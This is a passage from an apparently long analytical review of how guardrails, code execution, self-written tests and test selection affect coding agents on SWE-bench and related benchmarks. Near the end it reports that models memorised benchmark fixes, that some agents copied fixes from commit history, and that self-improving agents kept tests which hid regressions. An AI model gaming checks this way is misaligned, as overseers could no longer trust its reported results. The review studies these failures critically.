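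A guardrail may therefore mainly save steps, in which case its effect on the score depends on how many steps the agent is allowed. EviACT's three guardrails together cut the average number of tool calls per task from 39.3 to 26.3. Meng and colleagues stopped every run after 56 calls or 45 minutes, including runs of mini-SWE-agent, which allows 250 steps by default. Under these limits, DeepSeek-V4-Pro resolved 65.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 75.6% in EviACT.

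Vals AI's leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a DeepSeek V4 Pro model at 96.4% in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold without guardrails. That is far above both of Meng and colleagues' results. The model version may differ as well as the limits, so the 31-point difference can't be attributed to the limits alone. But it is three times the difference between the two scaffolds, so it is risky to assume that EviACT would still lead under a more generous limit.

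SWE-bench Verified can no longer settle the question, because Claude Opus 5 already scores 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent and a guardrail could add at most 3 points. Harder or newer tasks leave more room for improvement. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Live, which draws on recent issues, Meng and colleagues found that mini-SWE-agent solved 25% and EviACT solved 44%, again with at most 56 calls.

A better test would use one scaffold and change only whether its edit guardrail is enforced, advisory or absent. It would repeat this with weak and strong models, under tight and generous step limits, on tasks that the strong models still often fail. Neither of the two guardrail ablations did this. Yang and colleagues used only GPT-4 Turbo. Meng and colleagues ran EviACT with five main models but removed its guardrails only for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Meng and colleagues did find that the compile gate rejected fewer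 patches from stronger models, with 2.66 rejections per task for GPT-4o and 0.8 for Claude Opus 5.5.

The test should also count faulty edits, because a guardrail can help only in runs that contain one. If half of a weak model's runs contain a faulty edit and the guardrail raises success in those runs by 6 points, the overall gain is 3 points. If a stronger model makes a faulty edit in only a tenth of its runs, the same benefit adds 0.6 points overall, far too little to detect on 300 tasks. To detect the effect, the researchers could run the linter silently in the version without a guardrail and compare only the runs in which the linter found an error.

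## What happens when coding agents cannot run code

A linter can tell whether code is well formed, but an agent usually has to run the code to see whether a fix works. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,745 public trajectories from the SWE-bench leaderboard, covering four scaffolds and twelve models, and found that agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent ran tests 2.0 times per task, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands, another open-source scaffold, ran them 18.7 times.

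With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, 42% of test runs passed in the first third of the trajectory and 72% in the last third. The pass rate would rise even if every first fix were right, because early test runs often serve to reproduce the bug, and a good reproduction fails until the bug is fixed. The increase is therefore weak evidence that agents were correcting their mistakes. Measuring what test runs contribute requires seeing how agents perform without them.

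### Five levels of access

Lin and colleagues did this with the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 of SWE-bench Verified. They used three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting, and OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker open-weight model. Each agent attempted each task once under five conditions, which makes 3,000 runs:

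- **Prohibited:** the prompt forbids running tests or project scripts, and the environment lacks the packages that the project needs. The agent can still search, read and edit files, and use Python for simple commands.
- **Quota of one** and **quota of three:** the prompt allows one or three test runs, and a small script counts as 0.3 of a run.
- **Cost reminder:** the agent may run anything, but the prompt asks it to keep the cost in mind.
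- **Unrestricted:** the prompt sets no limits.

Because each benchmark contributed 100 tasks, the resolve rates below are also numbers of tasks.

| Agent and benchmark | Prohibited | Quota of one | Quota of three | Cost reminder | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
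| Codex, Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

Unrestricted code execution raised the two commercial agents' scores by an average of 1.25 points. With it, Claude Code solved one more task on Lite and three more on Verified, while Codex solved one fewer on Lite and two more on Verified.

Codex obeyed the prohibition almost perfectly. Claude Code still attempted about 0.8 test runs per task, and just under 0.4 per task returned a usable pass or fail, compared with about 5 when it had free access. To rule out these results as an explanation, Lin and colleagues repeated Claude Code's Verified runs with a scaffold that blocked the commands for running tests. The agent solved 63 tasks, compared with 67 when it had free access.

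The quotas restricted test runs much less than their names suggest. Under a quota of one, Claude Code attempted more than six test runs per task, and OpenCode attempted 12.9 on Lite, more than the 10.7 it attempted with no limit. OpenCode also did best under that quota. Lin and colleagues suggest that with free access, test output filled its small context window, and OpenCode did fail to produce any patch in half of its unrestricted Lite runs, against about a quarter under the quota. But fewer test runs can't explain the improvement, since OpenCode ran more of them under the quota. Perhaps the wording of the quota prompt led the model to start editing.

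Prohibiting code execution saved Claude Code far more tokens than Codex. Claude Code used 56% fewer on Lite and 62% fewer on Verified, and finished in about half the time. Codex used 13.5% fewer on Lite and under 1% fewer on Verified, possibly because it replaced testing with more reading and reasoning. Claude Code's results are also relevant to the idea that scaffolds help by using more computation. When it could run code freely, it used more than twice as many tokens and solved one to three more tasks per hundred.

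### How large an effect the data allow

Each agent attempted the same tasks with and without execution, so only the tasks whose outcome changed can show an effect. Of the 600 pairs of runs across the three agents, 547 had the same outcome both times. In 29 pairs the agent succeeded only with execution, and in 24 only without it.

Lin and colleagues interpret this to mean that execution helps and hurts about equally often. The data don't establish this, because agents' results vary between identical runs and each condition ran only once per task. Chance could account for many of the 53 changes. Codex's results on Lite give an idea of how much results vary. It solved 74 tasks with no test runs, 68 with about one attempted run per task, and 73 with more than three.

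The two commercial agents had 21 gains and 16 losses in 400 pairs. If the pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 4.2. This rules out a large benefit from execution on tasks like these, but not a modest one. The interval for Claude Code on Verified alone is much wider, from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 11.

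A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two conditions are equal, so Lin and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to check whether they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Of the six combinations of agent and benchmark, only Codex on Verified passed, with a reported 90% interval from −0.8 to 4.8. Even this result is borderline, because the usual formula for paired data, applied to the published three gains and one loss, puts the upper end at about 5.3, just above the 5-point limit. OpenCode solved only 6% to 14% of tasks in either condition, so its results show little about how tests affect a competent agent.

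### Why the tests changed so few outcomes

Lin and colleagues' first reason is that agents find the right file without running code. On tasks that Claude Code solved in both conditions, it edited a correct file 97.4% of the time with execution and 98.3% without. These figures were almost bound to be high, because a patch that passes the hidden tests has nearly always changed the right file. The tasks that an agent failed in both conditions are more informative. On those, Claude Code and Codex still edited a correct file in 85% to 91% of cases, and execution made a difference of less than 2 percentage points.

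Finding the right file was therefore rarely the obstacle, though finding the right place inside it may have been. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) compared 2,500 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that the choice of function helped separate successful runs from failed ones, while the choice of file was too coarse to do so. Lin and colleagues measured only files, so their data can't show whether a stack trace helps an agent find the right function.

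Test runs before the first edit often returned little useful information. On the tasks that Claude Code solved in both conditions, it made 164 such runs when it could run code freely. Only 80 returned something that could help locate the bug, such as a file path or a line number. The others ended in environment errors or uninformative output.

With free access, Claude Code edited the code only once in 54% of its runs, and Codex in 60.5%. In those runs, test results after the edit did not change the patch. A test could therefore have prompted a repair in at most 46% of Claude Code's runs and 39.5% of Codex's, and some of the later edits probably had other causes. This fits the earlier calculation that checks gain little on short tasks.

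The third reason is that the tests often passed when the patch was wrong. Among the tasks that failed in both conditions and on which the agent ran tests after editing, 81% of Claude Code's runs and all of Codex's had at least one passing test run. These shares are approximate because the paper's counts of these tasks differ between tables. One passing test run is also weak evidence of a false pass, since an agent can pass an unrelated existing test and fail a relevant one. Still, the figures suggest many false passes, as expected when an agent tests a fix against its own reading of the issue.

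OpenCode failed differently from the commercial agents. It ran tests after editing in only about half of the tasks it failed both ways, and a test passed in only 11% of those runs. In the earlier model's terms, the commercial agents seem to have had a low detection share *d*, and OpenCode a low repair share *r*. Running more tests would help neither much. The commercial agents would need tests that expose the errors they now miss, and OpenCode would need to get better at writing tests and acting on the results.

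### Larger fixes

If errors accumulate over a task, running tests should help more with larger fixes. To check this, Lin and colleagues grouped the Verified tasks by how many separate blocks of lines the human fix changed.

| Blocks changed | Tasks | Claude Code, prohibited | Claude Code, unrestricted | Codex, prohibited | Codex, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 72.6% | 79.0% | 80.6% | 83.9% |
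| 2–3 | 25 | 52.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 4 or more | 13 | 46.2% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

Claude Code did twice as well on the largest fixes when it could not run code. Lin and colleagues conclude from their data that execution does not help more with complex bugs, and they suggest that test output may distract the agent from reasoning about the whole problem.

But the group has only 13 tasks, and the percentages represent six solved tasks against three. A difference of three tasks is too small to refute such a claim, particularly when each condition ran once and Codex showed no difference. When Lin and colleagues divided the tasks by the number of files changed, the group with the most files changed had only six tasks. On the other 87 tasks, Claude Code solved 58 without execution and 64 with it, a gain of almost 7 points that could also be due to chance.

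The number of changed blocks is also a poor measure of a task's length. Renaming a function in five places changes five blocks but takes little thought. SWE-bench Verified also has few long tasks. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) cites an audit which found that most of the benchmark's tasks need changes in only one file. The experiment on execution therefore mostly tested short repairs, and its result may not hold for tasks that take a person several days.

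### Tests that agents write themselves

Most projects in SWE-bench already have tests, and an agent can run those or write new ones. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied the tests that agents wrote in 5,000 runs of mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file on 2.4% of the tasks and resolved 71.8% of all tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one on 83.6% and resolved 74.4%, and Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one on 97.6% and resolved 63.4%.

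So a model can score high while writing almost no test files. But the models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that test files are useless to the models that write them. Chen and colleagues therefore kept each model the same and changed its prompt, telling two models to write at least one new test file per task and two others to write none.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks on which it switched as told | Resolved before | Resolved after | 95% interval for the change, in points |
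|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 |

The totals changed by 0 to 13 tasks out of 500, and none of the changes is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. About one task in ten changed outcome, roughly the same share as for the commercial agents when Lin and colleagues removed execution. This strengthens the suspicion that most changes in both experiments are ordinary variation between runs.

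The two models that stopped writing tests both did slightly worse. Together they solved 22 fewer tasks in 1,000 attempts, and if the attempts are independent, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 0.6. On the 713 tasks where they switched from writing tests to writing none, they failed 91 they had solved before and solved 59 they had failed before, a net loss of 4.5 points. This comparison is less reliable because it selects tasks by whether the agent wrote tests. DeepSeek, for example, had written tests more often in the runs it solved, and a group that starts with many successes will tend to lose some on a second attempt. Still, the results are consistent with a small benefit from writing tests, and Chen and colleagues say the results don't establish that agents do equally well without them.

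Input token use changed much more than the score. Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens when told not to write tests, and DeepSeek used 33% fewer. GPT-5.2 used 9% more when told to write them.

All of these agents could still run the project's existing tests and try out code directly on the command line. The experiment therefore measures how much writing new test files adds to an agent's other checks, and it provides little evidence about agents that can't run anything. Each agent also ran only once per task with each revised prompt, and some of the runs with the original prompt used a different version of the scaffold or a different route to the model.

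It is hard to tell from the test files whether an agent is checking its code or gathering information. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 5 assertions (statements that fail if a condition doesn't hold) and about 20 print statements per task. All five models whose files Chen and colleagues analysed wrote more prints than assertions. An agent that prints a function's result may be looking for a mistake or just finding out how the function behaves. It can do neither without running code, so the small effect of removing execution in Lin and colleagues' experiment suggests that neither use contributes much, at least on tasks like theirs.

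How an agent reasons before it runs a test may matter more than whether it writes one. DeskCheck, the scaffold in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026), makes a model reason explicitly about the code at four stages, from locating the bug to validating the patch. On a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks, MiniMax-M3 resolved 68% with all of these steps and 53% with none, although the scaffold generated and ran tests in both cases. The largest single gain, from 61% to 68%, came when the model had to work out inputs and expected outputs before writing its tests. This gain may have come from better tests or from a better understanding of the issue.

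### Remembered fixes and faulty hidden tests

These comparisons depend on the hidden tests measuring whether a patch is right, and on the agent not having seen the answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) casts doubt on both. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500.

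In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests require details missing from the issue. One task is to make a program that draws code diagrams use Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A patch that works but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests cover more than the issue does. For example, the human patch for one mathematical function fixed three issues, but the agent sees the description of only one.

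An agent can't discover such requirements by running its own tests, so it will usually fail the task whether or not it can execute code. This shrinks the measured difference, though the effect is fairly small. If the agent fails a sixth of the tasks either way, a benefit of 3.6 points on the others appears as 3 points overall.

Faulty hidden tests are a bigger problem for the explanation based on false passes. If the flawed tasks were spread evenly, about 16 of the 100 Verified tasks that Lin and colleagues used would be flawed, and with free access Codex failed only 25 tasks and Claude Code 33. The official tests may therefore have rejected some correct patches that had passed the agent's own tests.

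Memorisation is the more serious problem. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one issue when given a short phrase from it. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. OpenAI also found strong signs that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorised tasks.

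A model that remembers a fix doesn't need a test to find it, so remembered fixes can reduce the measured benefit of running code. If an agent remembered the fixes for half the tasks, a 5-point benefit from execution on the other half would show up as 2.5 points overall. Nobody has measured the actual share of tasks with remembered fixes. But GPT-5.2, the model in the Codex runs, also resolved 71.8% of tasks while hardly writing a test file, so its success without tests is weaker evidence than it first appears.

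Lin and colleagues' first of two arguments against memorisation is that agents seldom wrote the same patch in both conditions. The patches were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code, 14% for OpenCode and 1% for Codex, so word-for-word recitation is unlikely to be the main explanation. However, a model can still remember which function to change and what the change should achieve, and write the code differently each time.

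The paper's second argument is that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenCode showed no benefit from execution either. But the cutoff doesn't show that the model never saw the fixes, because Verified is a selection from a benchmark released in 2023, and the fixes were on GitHub before that. OpenCode also solved too few tasks to be a useful comparison.

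OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation later the same year. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and software engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% are unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit history.

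Some of Pro's hidden tests have the opposite fault and cover too little, so an incomplete fix passes. This was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Such tests would also hide a benefit of execution. If one agent submits a partial fix, and another starts with the same fix but tests it, finds the missing case and completes it, both get the same credit. DeskCheck's 15-point gain is also harder to interpret, because a model that reasons more about expected behaviour may make fewer mistakes or may guess more of the unstated requirements.

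### The large effects in AgentForge

One ablation seems to contradict all this. In *AgentForge*, Kumar, Ali and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold in which GPT-4o plays five roles. The Planner divides up the task, the Coder writes the patch, the Tester writes tests, the Debugger revises the patch up to three times if the tests fail, and the Critic gives a final verdict. They removed one role at a time on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. The last column shows the loss divided by the full system's gain over the baseline, the same measure as in the first section.

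| Setup | Resolve rate | Points lost | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 42% | – | – |
| Without Critic | 38% | 4 | 14% |
| Without Debugger | 31% | 11 | 39% |
| Without Tester | 28% | 14 | 50% |
| Without Planner | 19% | 23 | 82% |
| Single call to GPT-4o | 14% | 28 | 100% |

Removing the Tester lowered the system's score by 14 points, about eleven times the average effect that Lin and colleagues found for the commercial agents. It also disabled the Debugger, which acts only when the Tester's tests fail. With the Tester but no Debugger, the system scored 31%, only 3 points higher than with neither, so most of the benefit came from the repairs.

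Kumar and colleagues call the loop of testing and debugging the main driver of performance, yet removing the Planner reduced performance more. This removal doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the Planner's plan decides when the other roles act. The paper describes what remains as a single coding step, which suggests that the tests were removed too. If so, the fall from 28% to 19% is a better estimate of the combined contribution of planning and the relevant files that the scaffold retrieves for the Planner.

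The baseline is weak because it is a single call to GPT-4o with the issue text and no tools, so the model can't open the file it is supposed to change. A scaffold could beat it just by showing the model the code, with or without tests. Kumar and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in a simple loop of up to ten steps in which it could read files, write code and run tests. The loop solved 12% of the full 300 tasks, compared with 14% for the single call and 40% for AgentForge. Access to test results was evidently not enough to produce AgentForge's gain.

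Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports a "patch rate" below the resolve rate for every system, though an agent can't resolve a task without a patch. It also attributes 34% of a group of eight failures to brittle tests, which isn't a whole number of cases.

Even if the 14 points are right, they measure something different from what Lin and colleagues measured, because running tests helps a scaffold much more when it has no other way of catching mistakes. Without the Tester, AgentForge has no step for revising a patch. Claude Code without execution can still reread the file, follow a function to the places that call it, reconsider its first idea and edit again. Its newer model is also better at getting the patch right the first time.

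## When a test helps and when it misleads

If an agent misreads an issue, the same mistake can shape both its patch and the test it writes for that patch, so the test can miss the error. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that fails only on an empty list. An agent that overlooks this detail may fix the function for ordinary lists and then test it with an ordinary list. The test passes, and the agent submits the patch with the bug still there. Shared misreadings would explain why so many of the failed runs that Lin and colleagues studied included a passing test.

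### How much a passing test proves

Suppose that 60% of an agent's patches are correct, and that its tests pass 90% of the correct patches but also 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 patches, 54 are correct and pass, and 20 are wrong and pass. The chance that a passing patch is correct is therefore 54/74, or 73%. More generally, if a share *p* of patches is correct, and a test passes a share *a* of the correct patches and *b* of the wrong ones, the chance is

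*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Passing the test would raise the probability that a patch is correct from 60% to 93% if the test passed only 10% of wrong patches, but would not change it if the test passed correct and wrong patches equally often.

A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example, a second test with the same pass rates but independent errors would raise the chance from 73% to 83% if both passed. If the second test shares the misreading and passes whatever the first one passed, the chance doesn't change.

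A failed test also prompts the agent to change the patch. Suppose the agent fixes a quarter of the wrong patches that fail and breaks half of the correct patches that fail. The table gives the results for 100 patches.

| Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Chance that a passing patch is correct | Patches fixed | Patches spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 93% | 9 | 3 | +6 |
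| 90% | 50% | 73% | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 70% | 50% | 68% | 5 | 9 | −4 |

The test in the last row still carries some information, since it passes correct patches more often than wrong ones. But an agent that acts on every failure would do better without the test.

### Separate agents for the test and the patch

Tao and colleagues designed ExecCritic, a bug-fixing scaffold, so that the agent that writes the patch has no influence on the test. A separate test agent reads the issue and the unfixed code, then writes a test. The scaffold runs this test on the unfixed code and accepts it only if it fails, because the bug is still there. The test agent gets up to five tries. Once the scaffold accepts a test, neither agent can change it.

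A separate repair agent writes a first patch without using the test. The scaffold then runs the test on the patched code. If the test fails, the repair agent receives the output, but not the test's code, and can revise the patch up to five times. As soon as the test passes, the scaffold submits the patch. The repair agent may submit a failing patch if it concludes that the test is wrong. If the test agent never produced an acceptable test, the scaffold submits the first patch.

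One of the Django tasks closely resembles the empty-list example. The first patch checked an argument's type only when the argument wasn't empty, so it skipped the check for an empty list. The test passed only if an empty list raised an error, and its failure led the repair agent to correct the condition.

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, with Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open-weight model, as the repair agent. Tao and colleagues varied the source of the tests and whether they had trained the repair agent. In the table, a valid test is one that fails on the unfixed code and passes on the human fix. The resolve rates are averages over three repair runs, all using the same test for a given issue.

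| Source of the tests | Issues with a valid test | Resolve rate, untrained repair agent | Resolve rate, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

With the same repair agent, tests from its own base model lowered the resolve rate by 3.9 points, while tests from OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by 4.1 points. Apart from a small effect of chance, the loss must come from false alarms, in which a test rejects a correct patch and the agent then breaks it. A test that wrongly passes the first patch can't lower the score below the baseline, because the scaffold submits that patch, as it would have without a test.

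Tao and colleagues trained the test agent and the repair agent separately, on tasks from another collection. The test agent first learned to imitate 5,000 runs of a stronger model. It was then rewarded, through reinforcement learning, for valid tests that separated other agents' correct patches from incorrect ones. The repair agent trained with one official test per task as feedback and received the highest reward for solving a task on the first attempt.

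With both roles trained, the system resolved 72.6% of tasks, 11.4 points more than the untrained repair agent without tests. Most of that gain, 7.1 points, came from better first patches, written before any test had failed. Feedback from the tests added the other 4.3.

Tao and colleagues did not match computation between runs with and without a test. The full system uses up to 60 turns to write a test for each task, and runs that needed a revision took 13 more turns on average. A fairer comparison would let the repair agent use as much computation without a test, for example on a second attempt. Extra revision alone is not enough, though, since the untrained model's tests also led to revisions and made the results worse.

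The experiment doesn't show how much separating the test writer from the patch writer contributes, because no version had one agent write both the patch and an equally thorough test in a single run. Separation alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5% to 85.7% when it filled both roles, but Qwen did worse with tests from a separate copy of itself. A fresh start may prevent some shared misreadings, but two copies of a model can still misread an issue in the same way.

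The output from a failed test can also help the agent find the bug. In a Sphinx task, the documentation tool split the type `dict(str, str)` at its comma, and the agent's first patch changed an unrelated parser. The test output still showed the split type, and the agent found the right parser within two revisions. In another task, the first patch caused endless recursion in Django, which was obvious from the error trace. That patch also failed all six of the existing tests that the official grader runs, so an ordinary test run would have exposed the mistake too. Tao and colleagues chose both cases because they ended well, so the cases illustrate how feedback can work but provide little evidence of how often it does.

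### The ceiling set by official tests

To estimate the potential gain from better tests, Tao and colleagues also gave the repair agent oracle feedback from the official tests that a correct fix must turn from failing to passing. GPT-5.6 Sol was the repair agent in these runs.

| Benchmark | No test | Its own tests | Official tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
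| SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |

On Verified, the official tests added 8.2 points, and the model's own tests added about half as much. On Pro, the official tests added 11.8 points and the model's own tests added 0.7, or 6% as much. Tao and colleagues suggest that this is because fixes on Pro have to satisfy more requirements. A Pro task has 14.4 official tests on average, compared with 3.0 on Verified, while ExecCritic's test agent writes tests for one behaviour per issue. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

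The 73.4% is a practical ceiling for this scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, though Tao and colleagues point out that it isn't a theoretical upper bound. An agent that was allowed more revisions or repaired errors better might exceed it with the same feedback.

The 11.8-point gain is probably too high as an upper limit for tests that an agent could write from the issue. OpenAI's audits found official tests that require details missing from the issue, such as a particular function name. When such a test fails, the agent can learn the name from the output. Part of the gain may therefore come from information about the grader, which the agent could not have in ordinary use, rather than from correcting avoidable errors.

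### Valid tests that cover part of an issue

A valid test can still mislead an agent if it covers only part of what the issue asks for. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Django, whose admin pages displayed Chinese characters as escape codes. The bug affected both an editable form and a read-only page. The test checked only the form, so the agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted a patch that left the read-only page broken.

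Guo and colleagues ran a preliminary study on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 normally writes its own test to reproduce a bug, and it solved 74 issues that way. When the researchers replaced this step with each of three specialised test generators, the agent solved 71, 71 and 73. One generator produced valid tests for 70 issues, but the agent solved only two more of those 70 than it had with its own tests. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they provide no evidence that a better test generator helps when the agent only tries to make the test pass.

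SWE-Doctor breaks the issue into separate requirements and writes a test for each. It then runs each test in a debugger, which can pause a program to inspect its variables, and records where the fault seems to be and how it spreads. Before mini-SWE-agent writes the patch, it receives these records and an instruction to check that it has covered every requirement.

On 107 Python bugs from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-Doctor resolved an average of 59.4% across five models, compared with 50.5% for plain mini-SWE-agent and 51.4% for Live-SWE-agent, the version in which models write their own tools. On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Doctor scored only 2 percentage points higher than mini-SWE-agent and cost nearly twice as much per issue.

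Guo and colleagues then removed parts of the system on 50 of the Pro issues, using GPT-5.4-mini.

| Setup | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-Doctor | 56% |
| One of the three test generators instead of a test per requirement | 46–48% |
| No debugger diagnosis | 48% |
| Plain mini-SWE-agent | 44% |

The losses of 8 to 10 points amount to four or five of the 50 issues. Variation between runs probably doesn't explain all of the losses, since five repeats of the full system had a standard deviation of 2 points. But the sample is small, and Guo and colleagues tested the removals with only one model.

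The results also suggest that the debugger helped by supplying information. On issues with valid tests, the resolve rate was 60% with or without the diagnosis. On issues whose tests would have rejected even the correct fix, the diagnosis raised the rate from 40.6% to 53.1%. Those tests were useless for judging a patch, but running them still showed the agent how the code behaved.

### Small sets of existing tests

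A project's existing tests come from people who had never seen the agent's patch, so any misreading of the issue by the agent can't have shaped them. Most of these tests pass on the unfixed code, so they can't show that the bug is gone, but they can show that a patch has broken something else. There are also too many to run after every edit, since the projects in SWE-bench Verified have almost 12,000 tests each on average.

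*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents TestPrune, a tool that selects about nine tests from a project's test suite. A language model predicts which functions the issue concerns and picks ten test files that seem relevant. TestPrune then measures which lines of those functions each test runs. It repeatedly selects the tests that cover the most lines not yet covered, and the model chooses among them when many are tied. The selected tests take 52 seconds to run on average, compared with almost 24 minutes for a full suite.

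The researchers gave two existing agents a command that runs the selected tests and told them to use it at the start and after writing a patch.

| Agent and benchmark | Solved before | Solved with TestPrune | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-bench Lite | 170 of 300 | 186 of 300 | 24 | 8 |
| Trae Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 325 of 500 | 351 of 500 | 43 | 17 |

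Both gains are about 5 points, and neither is likely to be due to chance. The cost per task fell by 23% for SWE-agent and 8% for Trae Agent. In one Django task, both versions of the agent began with the same wrong fix, which repaired complicated queries but broke simple ones. The agent with TestPrune ran the selected tests right after this patch and had a correct fix six steps later. The agent without TestPrune took longer to notice the breakage, spent more than 50 further steps fixing and breaking the code, and then submitted a wrong patch.

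In another task, the selected tests helped SWE-agent locate the bug rather than catch a mistake. It identified the faulty function from the tests' names, whereas without them it had patched the wrong function.

In most of the 25 tasks that the agents no longer solved, the selected tests covered the general behaviour of the code but missed the bug, and the agent stopped looking when they passed. In ExecCritic, a false pass can't lower the score below the baseline, because the agent has already finished its first patch. When an agent runs tests while it is still working, a false pass may end a search that would have succeeded.

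TestPrune's agents could already run any test in the project, and they gained 5 points when they received a good selection. Lin and colleagues' commercial agents gained 1.25 points from being able to run code at all. The studies used different models and tasks, but both results make sense if the choice of tests matters more than the ability to run them. TestPrune's agents used models from 2025, and newer models may choose relevant tests well enough without help.

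### Agents that write their own acceptance tests

Some agents improve a program over many rounds and also maintain the tests used to decide whether to keep each new version. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with programs that play Atari games. Over ten rounds, a model could rewrite both the program and its tests. The researchers then scored the final program in a hidden evaluation.

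In all 35 combinations of seven models and five games, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but in 15 of them it played worse than random moves would. GPT-5.5's programs got full marks on its own tests in every game, yet its Pong program got the lowest possible score when it played the game.

This evidence is a little less damning than it sounds. The hidden evaluation altered the games in ways the models couldn't have known about, such as sometimes repeating the previous move. In Pong, most models never found a working strategy, so their tests didn't cause the failure, though they did hide it.

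A program can get much worse during a run while still passing nearly all of its own tests. In the game Breakout, one of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's programs reached a hidden score of 17.6, dropped to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its pass rate on those tests stayed close to 100%. Allowing models only to make their tests stricter didn't solve the problem. Four of six models finished Breakout with a lower average score under this rule than without it.

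To fix this, the researchers added a hidden check that compares each new version with the current one. If the new version is clearly worse, the scaffold keeps the current one and tells the model only that the change was rejected. In a small Breakout experiment where each setup got the same number of proposed changes, four models averaged 15.4 with this check and 7.7 without any protection.

A gate that used the model's own tests and kept the old version after a failure averaged 13.9, so about four fifths of the gain needed no outside check. In the larger Breakout comparison, which didn't equalise the number of proposals, the hidden check did better than this gate for all five models that completed both. Scores varied widely between runs, so the size of the hidden check's advantage is uncertain.

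The paper also proves a limit on what any such gate can do. Let α be its rate of false alarms and β its rate of false passes. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the evidence available to the agent looks for good and bad changes. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both cases and 1 if the two never overlap. For a test that passes 90% of correct patches and 50% of wrong ones, the distance between its results is 0.4, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.6. An agent that has only this result can become stricter or more lenient, which trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, it needs better evidence. That evidence need not come from outside the agent, as long as it distinguishes good changes from bad ones.

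### Checks that agents can game

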